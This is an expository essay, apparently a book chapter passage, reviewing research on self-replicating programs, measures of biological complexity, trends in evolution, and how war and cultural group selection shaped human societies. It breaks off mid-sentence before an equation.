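Ray started with a working program, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that started without one. The main system, BFF, holds 131,072 programs, each starting as 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs them as one program and separates the halves again. Programs can overwrite themselves and each other while they run. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so very little happens at first, and no rule rewards copying. Even so, self-copying programs took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds.

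Replicators were rarely present at the start. They took over within 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, compared with 22 per cent of runs when the team planted one working replicator at the start. Replicators took over about as often without random mutation, and in one such version they did so about half the time.

The team got similar results with the instructions of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. Simple replicators spread first, and better ones that used the processor's memory-copying instructions later replaced them. But no replicators appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where the shortest one the team managed to write was 60 bytes long. None appeared in a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator either. Self-copying programs therefore don't arise easily in every system that can compute, perhaps because the simplest replicator is sometimes too long to appear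 by chance.

These replicators exploit other programs from the start, since each one copies itself by erasing whatever program it is joined to. The experiment shows that selection can begin without a designed ancestor, but it isn't evidence that selection leads to cooperation.

### Do mergers drive complexity?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues in *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (Nautilus, 2024) that scraps of code that happen to generate more code appear early in a run. Some of them combine into a full replicator because they generate more code together than apart, and further combinations produce more complex replicators. He thinks life developed in the same way, through alliances of molecules and then of cells, and that people and their technology are the latest such merger. *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (Complexity Digest, 2025), a lecture summary, presents merging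 as an alternative to evolution by random mutation and selection.

The idea that larger wholes form through mergers is much older than these experiments. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces it to the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that mitochondria and plastids came from bacteria, and to Nils Barricelli, who looked for mergers among patterns of numbers on early computers. Margulis was right about the bacteria. But a merger produces a new variant, as a mutation does, and selection then affects whether the variant spreads, so mergers aren't an alternative to selection. Bodies and insect colonies arose when relatives stayed together, so mergers of unrelated lineages can't explain all larger wholes.

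The digital evidence has weakened too, partly through a later study in *BFF* that Agüera y Arcas co-wrote (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). Earlier work had detected replicators only after they had taken over. The new study could find the first replicator in each run, using a detector that runs a program next to random bytes several times in a row and checks how much of the program survives.

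| How programs arise | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Pairs of programs run and rewrite each other | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful byte among the instructions | 94,000 |

The researchers helped the random method by choosing the mix of bytes. With an even mix, the interacting programs were faster. But making half the bytes instructions is a fairly obvious choice. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search.

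Knierim and colleagues also limited mergers, which they defined as copying a stretch of bytes that no earlier step had copied together. Replicators still appeared, at worst somewhat later, but they no longer took over. So mergers aren't needed for a replicator to appear in BFF, though they seem to matter for its spread. The team still thinks gene exchange is important in biology, but no longer considers BFF a good model of it.

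### Putting a price on theft

In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), Jha, Cicala and colleagues, again including Agüera y Arcas, gave programs energy and a way to steal it. Each run starts with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes, interpreted as a modified version of Z80 machine code. In every round, each program receives 24 units of energy and can save up to 255. The system then joins each program to a partner, and the two can read and overwrite each other's memory.

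Every instruction uses one unit of energy. The two programs run at the same time, and the chance that a program executes the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy. A program with 200 units therefore runs four times as fast as a partner with 50. A program reproduces by overwriting its partner with its own code. When the system separates the two halves, the new copy keeps whatever energy the partner had left.

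An instruction called STEAL takes energy from the partner and gives 80 per cent of it to the thief. The rest is lost. Suppose one theft removes 16 units and copying uses 11, the length of an efficient handwritten replicator. Each program's energy then changes over a round as follows.

| Change in A's energy | B doesn't steal | B steals |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't steal | +13 | −3 |
| A steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

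This is a prisoner's dilemma. Programs met at random and had no memory of earlier encounters, so the standard model implies that thieves take over. Instead, Jha and colleagues found that stealing fell to low levels, both when they fixed the size of each theft and when they let it evolve.

### How a thief could starve

The team's main explanation is that theft destroys energy the thief needs to copy itself. Suppose a thief and its partner have no savings, so they start with 48 units between them, and the thief steals with each of the 11 writes it needs. With each write, the partner loses 16 units, the thief gains 12.8 and the write uses 1, so the pair loses 4.2. After 11 writes the pair has lost 46.2 of its 48 units, and the thief has only just finished its copy.

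If each theft removes 32 units, the pair loses 7.4 with every write and runs out of energy after six. The system then separates a half-finished copy that can't reproduce. In general, the thief starves before it finishes if

2*ε* < *L*(1 + (1 − *α*)*δ*),

where *ε* is the energy each program receives per round, *L* is the number of writes, *δ* is the energy removed by each theft and *α* is the fraction passed on. With the values above, the limit is a theft of about 17 units.

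Programs that don't steal can accumulate energy. When two of them meet, each can save 13 units a round and reach the maximum of 255 after 18 rounds. A program with 255 units that meets a thief with 24 at first executes about 91 per cent of the instructions, so it has a good chance of overwriting the thief before losing much energy. In one recorded encounter, a thief started with less energy than its partner and pulled ahead by stealing twice. But the partner had already overwritten part of the thief's code, which made the thief jump to a halt instruction, and the partner then copied itself over the thief.

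The starvation calculation has a gap because it counts thefts from a partner with no energy left. Eleven thefts of 16 units would remove 176 units, but the partner starts with 24. If theft stops when the partner is empty, the thief can destroy at most a fifth of those 24 units, which leaves plenty for copying. Starvation is more plausible when two thieves meet, since each can steal back what the other took, and a fifth of the stolen energy is lost each time. Thieves would then do badly against each other, as hawks do. The experiments track each program's actual energy, so the gap affects the explanation but not the results.

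### Testing the explanation

Theft might also have stayed rare because mutations kept breaking the STEAL instruction. To test this, Jha and colleagues switched mutation off, put working replicators into 1 per cent of a random population, and independently put STEAL into 1 per cent. Thieves stayed below 20 per cent, whether programs met at random or met only their neighbours. They did much worse when each theft removed 32 units than when it removed 16, as the starvation limit implies. But even in this favourable case, thieves only remained a minority and didn't die out.

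The results of a second test fit the starvation explanation less well. The team shortened STEAL to a single byte, which made it easier to evolve and harder to break, and tried 24 combinations of theft size and efficiency with ten runs each. Thieves averaged 21 per cent of the population when they received a quarter of what they removed, and 20 per cent when they received 95 per cent. Their share was 11 per cent when each theft removed 4 units, 17 per cent at 8 units, 31 per cent at 16, 8 per cent at 24, 23 per cent at 32 and 30 per cent at 64.

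Jha and colleagues are right to conclude that the waste alone can't explain why theft is rare, but the figures are also evidence against starvation as the main cause. By their formula, a thief that receives 95 per cent wouldn't starve at any of these sizes, while one that receives a quarter would starve at all but the smallest. Yet thieves were about equally common in both cases.

Theft also came back when the team changed the rules. In one version, neighbouring programs met, the one with more energy always ran first, and programs with more than 128 units received no free energy. Whether programs stole or shared depended on which program supplied the energy for an instruction. When the program running the instruction supplied it and each theft removed 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population. When the program whose memory the instruction used supplied it instead, a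 new instruction for giving energy away became dominant.

### When energy is uneven

With equal energy for everyone, stealing stayed rare in both randomly mixed and local populations. But where programs met only their four nearest neighbours, they became more complex and more alike. (The team measured complexity by how much structure a compression program could find beyond the frequencies of single bytes.)

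The difference was much larger when the energy a program received depended on its location. Randomly mixed populations collapsed to simple programs with little energy, while local populations kept more energy and evolved complex replicators. These appeared first in the rich areas and later spread to poorer ones.

Local copying produces assortment, because a program's neighbours are often its relatives. It also gives a lineage in a rich area time to improve before it has to survive in a poor one. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Its clearest results are about energy and complexity, so it doesn't show that uneven energy makes thieves win in a mixed population.

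### The order of events

Jha and colleagues also built a simpler model to test whether the timing of reproduction matters. It has 1,000 agents, each of which either always cooperates or always defects. They meet at random and keep their energy between meetings. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2.

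In every meeting, one agent's strategy also replaces the other's. Each agent's chance of imposing its strategy equals its share of the pair's combined energy. All three versions of the model use the same payoffs and differ only in the order of events.

| Order of events | Who takes over |
|---|---|
| Interact, hold the contest, copy | Defectors |
| Hold the contest, interact, copy | Cooperators |
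| Hold the contest, copy, interact | Cooperators |

If a cooperator and a defector with 10 units each interact before they compete, the cooperator enters the contest with 8 units and the defector with 13.5, so the defector wins 63 per cent of the time.

If the contest comes before the interaction, the cooperator and the defector have an even chance of winning. The defector still gains 3.5 units, but whichever strategy wins ends up in both places, with all 21.5 units. Exploiting the partner therefore helps the defector's strategy no more than the cooperator's, and the pair's total matters instead. Two cooperators gain 4 units in total, a mixed pair gains 1.5 and two defectors lose 1. Replacing a defector with a cooperator thus adds 2.5 units to what the winning strategy inherits, so cooperators become richer on average and win more of the later contests.

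If copying also comes before the interaction, every agent interacts with a copy of itself, which is complete assortment even though the agents met at random. The result is therefore less of an exception to the usual theory than it appears from the random mixing.

The team then let agents inherit the order of events along with their strategy. Cooperators took over when mutual defection destroyed energy or left it unchanged, and they kept a substantial share of the population when mutual defection created energy. But the three orders were equally common at the start, and two of them favour cooperators. The model shows that timing can change which strategy wins, but it doesn't show that evolution tends to produce the timing cooperators need. An animal that steals food, eats it and then breeds follows the first order, in which defectors win.

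The link to the Z80 programs is also uncertain, because the programs can mix stealing and copying in any order. Jha and colleagues leave open why programs would evolve one order instead of another.

### Cooperators that erase their partners

In the main experiment, a cooperator is any program that doesn't steal while it copies itself. It still reproduces by erasing its partner, and if it succeeds, its copy gets the energy it didn't steal. Much of the benefit of its restraint therefore goes to its own offspring. The cooperators win, but Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't harmless.

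The team excluded theft in which the thief gains everything the victim loses, because mutual theft would then destroy nothing and there would be no dilemma. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about such zero-sum theft.

In another experiment, pairs of programs could earn energy by doing arithmetic. If both solved a joint problem, each earned 6 times the usual 24 units, and if both solved their own problems, each earned 5 times. If only one solved the joint problem, it earned 2 times the usual amount, while the other earned 7 times for solving its own. Programs mostly evolved to solve the joint problem, especially where they met only their neighbours. Stealing increased for a while as this happened, then declined.

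The joint problem required adding two numbers, one held by each program, and each program could read the other's number directly. When programs had to find their own way to pass the numbers on, they solved the problem much less often. Open memory also lets a program defend itself by overwriting a thief's code. In Tierra, a program could run its neighbour's code but couldn't overwrite it, so a host couldn't disable a parasite that way.

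## Whether selection makes life more complex

Jha and colleagues could measure the complexity of their programs by compressing them, but biologists have no comparable measure for a whole organism. Most people would rank a person as more complex than a fish, and a fish as more complex than a bacterium. In *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, McShea (1996) asks whether such rankings reflect anything except resemblance to people.

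### Measures that disagree

McShea defines complexity narrowly so that researchers can count it. One measure is the number of kinds of parts in an organism, such as cell types. This count doesn't depend on whether the parts work, so a wrecked car can be as complex as a working one. McShea accepts this because researchers must measure complexity and performance separately to find out whether complex organisms work better. Another measure is the number of levels of nesting, which rises with each major transition in which individuals become parts of a larger individual. Geneticists often count genes or letters of DNA instead.

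Functional information, an idea of the biochemist Jack Szostak, brings performance back in. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, give the formula

*I*(*E*ₓ) = −log₂ *F*(*E*ₓ).

Here *E*ₓ is how well something performs function *x*, and *F*(*E*ₓ) is the fraction of all possible arrangements of its parts that perform *x* at least as well. For example, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible ten-letter RNA molecules. If only 16 of them can speed up some reaction by a given amount, each of the 16 has at least 16 bits of functional information for that reaction. If only one can, it has 20 bits, the maximum for that length. The same molecule may have no functional information for a different reaction.

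An organism can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. The South American lungfish has about 30 times as much DNA as a person, but roughly as many genes and the same levels of nesting. Biologists have counted more cell types in people, but they have also studied people much more closely. A honeybee colony has one more level of nesting than a lungfish or a person, though a bee's genome is less than a tenth the size of a person's. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* compares the shapes of living things. Single-celled organisms with long, thin spines or other projections are the most irregular by one of its measures, but they would rank last by number of cell types.

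McShea therefore doubts that overall complexity is a useful idea. Similarly, a balloon is larger than a cannonball by volume but smaller by mass, and there is no need to know which is larger overall.

### A drunkard between a wall and a gutter

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared the history of complexity to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between the wall of a bar and the gutter. Each step is as likely to go towards the wall as away from it, but he can't go through the wall, so he eventually ends up in the gutter. Life probably began close to a similar limit, the minimum complexity an organism needs to reproduce.

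Suppose that 1,024 lineages start with a complexity of 1, the lowest possible value. At each step, a lineage is equally likely to gain or lose one unit, but a lineage at 1 that would lose a unit stays at 1. The expected results are as follows.

| Steps | Lineages at 1 | Average complexity | Most complex lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 384 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 10 | 252 | 3.1 | 11 |
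| 100 | about 81 | 8.5 | about 35 |

The maximum and average complexity both rise, although complexity gives no advantage and no lineage tends to gain it. After 100 steps, 1 is still the most common value. If the lineages start at 50 instead, far from the wall, some gain complexity and some lose it, and the average after ten steps is still 50.

McShea calls a rise of this kind passive. In a driven trend, by contrast, increases outnumber decreases within lineages, with or without a wall. According to *Complexity and technological evolution*, the same reasoning may apply to machines, and the evidence for an overall rise in technological complexity is scarce and inconclusive.

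A passive trend can still involve selection. Every step in the table could be an adaptation, as long as conditions favoured simpler forms as often as more complex ones. Even without selection for complexity, a trend could be driven by mutations that add parts more often than they remove them.

### Testing for a bias

McShea describes a test based on the simplest members of a group. If they become more complex while the group grows more diverse, something is probably pushing complexity upwards. If they stay simple, the trend could be passive or weakly driven, because a weak push leaves some lineages simple. The survival of bacteria therefore doesn't rule out a driven trend.

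Researchers can test this more directly by comparing ancestors with their descendants in lineages that began far from the lower limit. In a passive trend, about half the descendants should be simpler than their ancestors. Researchers can also examine a single branch that began well above the limit. If its members spread out evenly in both directions, the branch shows no evidence of a bias toward complexity. If their distribution has a long tail on the complex side, as the whole group's does, the trend is probably driven.

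McShea reviewed the animal evidence in 1996 and found mixed results. Aquatic arthropods, which include crabs and trilobites, evolved more kinds of limb during the first half of their history, and then the number levelled off. The minimum number of kinds also rose for a time, which suggests a bias towards increase. A mammal's vertebrae differ from one another more than a fish's do, but comparisons of ancestors and descendants showed no such bias. In ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, the seams in the shell became more intricate and later slightly less so. Corals became less colonial on average, while sponges became more so.

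McShea concluded with what he called "an emphatic agnosticism". He also warned that researchers could often foresee a trend before measuring it, so they may have chosen groups that would show one. This is a good reason not to treat a count of published increases as evidence of a tendency.

### Crustacean limbs and the size of sea animals

One of the best cases for a driven trend comes from crustaceans, the group that includes crabs, shrimps and barnacles. *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea* (Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills, 2008) measured how much the limbs differ along each animal's body. A crustacean with many identical limbs scores low, and one with separate limbs for feeding, walking and swimming scores high. Limbs became more varied across 66 major groups in the fossil record.

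The team then matched 12 groups that died out more than 250 million years ago with related groups alive today. The living group had more varied limbs in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the measure. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 10 or more increases would occur about 2 per cent of the time. New groups also tended to have more kinds of limb than the average for their time, while groups that were dying out had limbs that were more alike.

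Adamowicz and colleagues call the trend towards specialised limbs "probably driven". This is fair, because many separate lineages changed in the same direction, as they would if specialised limbs do their jobs better. But limbs are only one part of the body, and other measures of complexity may decrease. Adamowicz and Purvis (2006), in *From More to Fewer?*, studied the old idea that evolution reduces the number of repeated parts, and concluded that this may be an important trend but isn't a law. A crustacean can have fewer limbs than its ancestors but more kinds of limb. *Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis exemplified by a new radiodont* adds that the pace of specialisation among arthropods is still unclear, although the increase seems well established.

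Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals*, studied a much larger sample, 17,208 genera spanning 542 million years. Over that time, the average volume of a marine animal grew 150-fold, while the maximum grew more than 100,000-fold and the minimum shrank by less than a factor of ten. The team also simulated lineages that started small and changed size at random, but these simulations couldn't reproduce the fossil record (Stanford University, *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds*, 2015).

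The stable minimum would not have revealed this, so that test can rule out little. Most of the increase came from classes of large animals splitting into more genera than classes of small ones, not from a general advantage of being bigger than one's neighbours. In any case, the study measured size rather than complexity, and a large clam has about as many kinds of parts as a small one.

### How complexity can rise without selection

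McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argued in *Biology's First Law* (2010) that complexity tends to increase even without selection. They compare an organism to a new picket fence. The pickets start out identical but gradually come to differ as each collects its own stains and chips. Repeated parts of a body should also grow more different as mutations accumulate.

Suppose two parts start at the same length, and each changes at random by about 1 per cent per generation, independently of the other. If σ² is the variance of each change, the expected squared difference after *t* generations is 2σ²*t*, so the parts typically differ by about 14 per cent after 100 generations. Selection often prevents this, since an animal with legs of unequal length runs badly.

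In 2013 Leonore Fleming and McShea compared laboratory mutants of the fruit fly with normal flies and found that the mutants were more complex. Flies that would die in the wild can survive in a laboratory, so the result supports the idea that mutation makes parts more different when selection doesn't remove the mutants. But the result depends on counting any difference between parts as complexity, so that even mismatched wings make a fly more complex. The idea also doesn't explain how wings evolved.

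Parts can also come to depend on each other without selection. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) describes how an organism can acquire a complicated mechanism through steps that bring no benefit. In 2012, Gregory Finnigan and colleagues reported an example in fungi. A pump in their cells contains a ring of three kinds of protein, where the ancestral ring had two. The gene for one ancestral protein was duplicated, and the protein made by each copy then lost the ability to fit into some of the positions in the ring, so the cell now needs both copies. When the team reconstructed the ancestral protein and put it into yeast, it could do the work of both.

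The geneticist Michael Lynch applies similar reasoning to genomes. He argues that extra DNA is slightly harmful because it gives mutations more places to do damage. Selection can remove it from very large populations, but in small ones random changes, known as genetic drift, matter more. Suppose each copy of an extra stretch of DNA lowers fitness by one part in a million. In a population of 10,000 breeding individuals, it spreads to everyone 98 per cent as often as a harmless stretch would. In a population of 100 million, it practically never does. Lynch (2011), in *Statistical Inference on the Mechanisms of Genome Evolution*, stresses that this is not a neutral theory, since it depends on extra DNA being harmful.

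Bacteria have enormous populations and compact genomes, while vertebrates have small populations and large genomes, as Lynch would expect. But vertebrates are related, so many of them may have inherited their large genomes from a common ancestor. Whitney and Garland (2010), in *Did Genetic Drift Drive Increases in Genome Complexity?*, reanalysed about 30 species, accounting for shared ancestry. They found no significant link between genome size or gene number and a measure that combines population size with mutation rate. *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* corrected for differences in mutation rate and also found no significant link between population size and genome size. Marino, Debaecker and colleagues (2025), in *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size*, came to the same conclusion for animals.

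These results seriously weaken Lynch's explanation of why some species have larger genomes than others, but they don't show that the extra DNA is useful. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a person, and nobody has found a function for the extra DNA.

### When simpler variants win

In 1967 Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a virus's RNA in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of building blocks. They repeatedly moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube, allowing less and less time for copying. Outside the laboratory, the virus's RNA has to carry instructions for the enzyme and for a protein coat. In the tube it needed neither set of instructions, and shorter molecules took less time to copy. By the 74th transfer the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. It could no longer infect bacteria, but it replicated much faster than the original RNA.

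Parasites and symbionts can also become simpler when their hosts supply what they need. Myxozoans, a group of fish parasites, descend from relatives of jellyfish, but many consist of only a few cells for part of their lives. The bacterium *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids and makes nutrients for them, has about 600 genes, while its relative *E. coli* has more than 4,000. *Rhizome of life, catastrophes, sequence exchanges, gene creations, and giant viruses* notes that many bacteria that can live only inside other cells have evolved smaller genomes.

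Selection may not have caused all these losses. An aphid passes on relatively few *Buchnera* to its offspring, so a harmful deletion can spread by chance. Selection is a more likely cause in *Pelagibacter*, a free-living ocean bacterium that is among the most abundant organisms on Earth. It has only about 1,400 genes, fewer than most free-living bacteria.

### Parasites that made their hosts more complex

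Parasites can make their hosts more complex, even though they often become simpler themselves. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, tested this in Avida, a system of self-copying programs that succeeded Tierra. Host programs obtained resources by performing logic functions on binary numbers. NAND was the only function they could perform with a single instruction, and they had to build the others from it. The team measured a function's complexity by the smallest number of NAND operations it needs. NOT needs one, and the most complex function, EQU, which tests whether two bits are equal, needs five.

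Parasites could infect a host only if they performed at least one of the functions the host performed, and an infection took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. Every host population started with the function NOT, and hosts received no extra resources for performing more complex functions. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Complexity also rose a little without parasites. Zaman and colleagues attribute this to Gould's drunkard's walk, since the hosts had started with the simplest function and couldn't become any simpler.

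A host could escape its current parasites by switching functions. But parasites evolved to perform four or five functions each, so they could still infect types of host that had become rare. Hosts, which mostly performed only one function at a time, therefore had to find new functions to escape. If the parasites had lost the old functions, hosts could have switched back to them, and the two sides would have repeated the same cycle.

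To test this explanation, the team repeatedly kept only one mutant host and one mutant parasite, which removed most of the variety among the parasites. The hosts then became no more complex than hosts that had never met a parasite. In other runs, the parasites couldn't respond to the hosts. The team either used a fixed mixture of parasites, taken from halfway through an earlier run, or replayed the parasites' changes from that run. In both cases, the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond.

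The experiment is strong evidence that conflict can increase complexity, though its rules favoured that result. Parasites gave new kinds of host an advantage, and hosts that began with the simplest function had few ways to become new without becoming more complex. Real hosts can sometimes escape parasites by losing a trait. For example, many people of West and Central African descent resist one kind of malaria because their red blood cells lack a protein that the parasite uses to get in. Avida programs can also evolve EQU without parasites, as 23 of 50 populations did in an earlier experiment that gave larger rewards for harder functions.

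### Why one competitor seldom takes over

If selection always left a single winner, hosts, parasites and their successors would have fewer opportunities to shape one another. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked why so many species of plankton coexist instead. Simple models predict that when species compete for the same few resources under constant conditions, no more species can survive than there are limiting resources. Microscopic algae compete for light and a handful of nutrients, yet a small lake may contain dozens of species. Ecologists call this the paradox of the plankton.

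Hutchinson's main answer was that conditions change before any species can displace the others. Suppose two algae start out equally common, divide about once a day, and one grows 1 per cent more per generation than the other. The faster-growing one would take about 460 days to reach 99 per cent of the population. The season would change long before then, and the new conditions might favour its rival.

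Later work found that species can coexist even when the weather doesn't change. In 1999 Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing showed in a model that competition for three or more resources can make populations rise and fall indefinitely, so many more species survive than the simple rule allows. Viruses and grazing animals also attack common species more than rare ones, a case of frequency-dependent selection.

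Competitors can create resources for one another. Since 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks with glucose as their main food. In one population, two types have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, partly because one is better at using acetate, a waste product the bacteria release when they consume glucose. Selection has kept improving both types, so a better competitor doesn't necessarily reduce a population to a single type, though this doesn't show that the individual bacteria became more complex.

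### Is there a law of increasing function?

Wong and colleagues propose a law of nature under which the functional information of a system will increase if many of its possible configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. They apply it to stars and minerals as well as organisms. Stars made heavier elements from hydrogen and helium, and about 20 early minerals preceded the more than 5,900 that mineralogists now recognise on Earth. They argue that in both cases stable arrangements persist and become the material for new ones.

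Nobody can calculate functional information for most of the systems the law covers, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher would have to know how well every possible arrangement performs the function, including arrangements that have never existed. The calculation is feasible for short RNA molecules but not for a beetle.

The law also comes close to being true by definition. For a fixed function and a fixed set of possibilities, better performance never lowers functional information, because raising the standard never increases the number of arrangements that meet it. The law then amounts to the claim that selection for a function improves the function. Wong and colleagues also define an evolving system as one that shows increasing diversity, distribution and patterned behaviour, so their definition already includes much of the increase the law is supposed to explain.

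The law's definite predictions can be wrong. In a small population with many harmful mutations, performance can decline even though selection favours the best performers. Lynch (2025), in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, complains that physicists, chemists and geologists announce new principles of evolution without knowing biologists' existing theory. According to *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025), on Why Evolution Is True, one idea he criticises is that natural selection inevitably makes organisms complex. Root-Bernstein (2024), in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, had already objected to that idea in a letter to the journal that published the proposal.

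*Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, a 2026 review, adopts the law, compares it to the second law of thermodynamics, and describes life as progressing towards greater integration and better information processing. Even if the law is true, such progress doesn't follow from it, because a function can be as simple as copying quickly. Spiegelman's RNA evolved to copy faster while losing most of its genome.

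## War, trade and the growth of human societies

Unlike Spiegelman's RNA, which became shorter, human societies have mostly become larger and more complex. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) finds that the largest polity, or independent political unit, grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion in 12,000 years. Genetic change probably explains little of this growth, because it took fewer than 500 generations and a child born to foragers can grow up to be a civil servant. If selection was responsible, it must have acted mainly on customs and institutions.

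### How customs compete

Cultural group selection is the spread of customs that help the groups that have them, either because those groups outlast others or because other groups copy them. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* lists two requirements: groups must differ in their customs, and some customs must spread between groups more than others. The differences must also persist, and they can because children learn from the people around them and punishment can keep almost any rule in place once the rule is common.

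Imitation works best for customs that outsiders can see. Maine lobstermen form territorial gangs, and a gang might notice the radio antennas on its neighbours' boats and buy some. A good bookkeeping system is harder to spot, so it might spread only because gangs without it fail while gangs with it grow. Customs also spread when people move to a more successful group and adopt its way of life.

Conquest can spread a custom faster than the conquerors' genes. In the nineteenth century the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, took over much of the land of their neighbours, the Dinka. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced their success partly to marriage customs that tied more distant kin together, which let the Nuer gather larger war parties. They absorbed many Dinka, who then lived as Nuer.

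This process is usually slow. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied records from New Guinea, where between 2 and 31 per cent of groups died out each generation. They estimated that replacing one custom this way would take 500 to 1,000 years.

Even so, selection between groups can act more strongly on culture than on genes, because groups differ more in culture. Adrian Bell and colleagues found in 2009 that about 8 per cent of the variation in survey answers lay between neighbouring countries, compared with 0.5 per cent of genetic variation. In Hamilton's rule, *r* can stand for the share of variation between groups. If people inherited customs the way they inherit genes, a helpful custom could spread when its benefit to others was more than 12.5 times the loss to the person who followed it. For a helpful gene, the benefit would have to be more than 200 times the loss.

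But people can choose their customs, unlike their genes. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Japan modelled its navy on Britain's and its army first on France's and then on Germany's. Reformers also design institutions for a purpose. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, argues that people evaluate norms and shape them to suit themselves, though many models assume that they copy the majority and punish anyone who breaks the rules. *Why humans might help strangers* points to models in which copying the majority makes helping harder to evolve. If powerful people shape norms to suit themselves, a custom may be common because it benefits them rather than the group.

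In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) tested the theory with 759 people from four groups of Kenyan herders. People were more willing to cooperate with members of other groups whose culture was similar to their own, as the theory predicts. But cooperation could also cause the similarity, since groups that trade and intermarry may become more alike.

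### Generous at home, hostile abroad

Darwin suggested that war might favour groups whose members are loyal to one another. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) also asked why groups would fight at all. They simulated a population of 20 groups of 26 adults. Each adult is either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial").

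An altruist gives up 0.01 units of payoff to produce a benefit of 0.02. All 26 members of the group share the benefit, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains up to 0.026, and hostile people gain nothing. Selection within a group therefore works against both altruism and hostility.

The more hostile people there are in two groups, the more likely relations are to turn hostile, and war is most likely if one side has many more fighters. Only parochial altruists fight, because tolerant people aren't hostile to outsiders and selfish people won't risk their lives for the group. A war kills 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger side wins, more of the losers die, and how many depends on the imbalance in fighters. For example, if fighters make up 60 per cent of the winners and 40 per cent of the losers, half of the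 remaining losers die. The winners' children replace the dead.

Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders does well alone. Hostile people who won't fight lose the gains from peace and get nothing in return, and altruistic groups can't grow unless they conquer other groups. But the two traits can spread together, and the population spends most of its time near one of two states. In the first, about 15 per cent of people are altruistic and about 15 per cent are hostile. In the second, both figures are about 85 per cent and three-quarters of meetings between groups are hostile. War in the second state kills 3.6 per cent of the population each generation, less than a third of one estimate for early human societies.

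People are worse off in the warlike state. When everyone is a parochial altruist, each person gets a payoff of 0.01 and may die in battle, compared with 0.026 when everyone is tolerant and selfish. If everyone were tolerant and generous, each would get 0.036, but such a population doesn't last, because anyone who stops contributing does better. So even when selection produces cooperation, it can fail to produce the kind that would benefit people most.

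Choi and Bowles stress that nobody has found genes like the ones in their model. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* describes the evidence as mixed on whether altruism and hostility to outsiders occur together. As it stands, the model also can't explain states, because parochial altruists become rarer in it as groups get larger or more people migrate.

### War and the size of states

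In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) simulated much larger groups. They divided Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres wide, and each square with farming began as an independent polity. Polities could acquire institutions that held large populations together, but these took resources to maintain and tended to disappear unless something favoured them. Polities with more of these institutions won more wars and broke up less often, and winners sometimes imposed their institutions on the losers. Better military technology made this more likely. This technology started near the Eurasian steppe, where people first used horses in war, and spread from there.

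The simulation was a good fit, accounting for 65 per cent of the variation in where and when large states existed between 1500 BC and AD 1500. Without the spread of military technology, it accounted for only 16 per cent. But the researchers assumed that war made the institutions worth having, so the result can't show that a model based on trade would have done worse.

Turchin and other researchers then built Seshat, a database of what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) used it to compare 414 polities from 30 regions over about 10,000 years. The team combined 51 variables into nine characteristics, such as population, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. A single statistical component, roughly a weighted average of the nine, accounted for 77 per cent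 of the variation. Societies with large populations therefore usually also had officials, writing and money, even on continents that had no contact with one another. The team added that more complex societies aren't necessarily better.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, tested 17 possible reasons why societies grew, using data on 373 societies from 35 regions. They compared more than 100,000 combinations of variables to see which predicted a society's size, hierarchy and government a century later. Agriculture and military technology predicted all three, and the arrival of iron and cavalry had the strongest effect. Irrigation, markets, money and public works such as roads weren't in any of the best models.

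Their equation for size is

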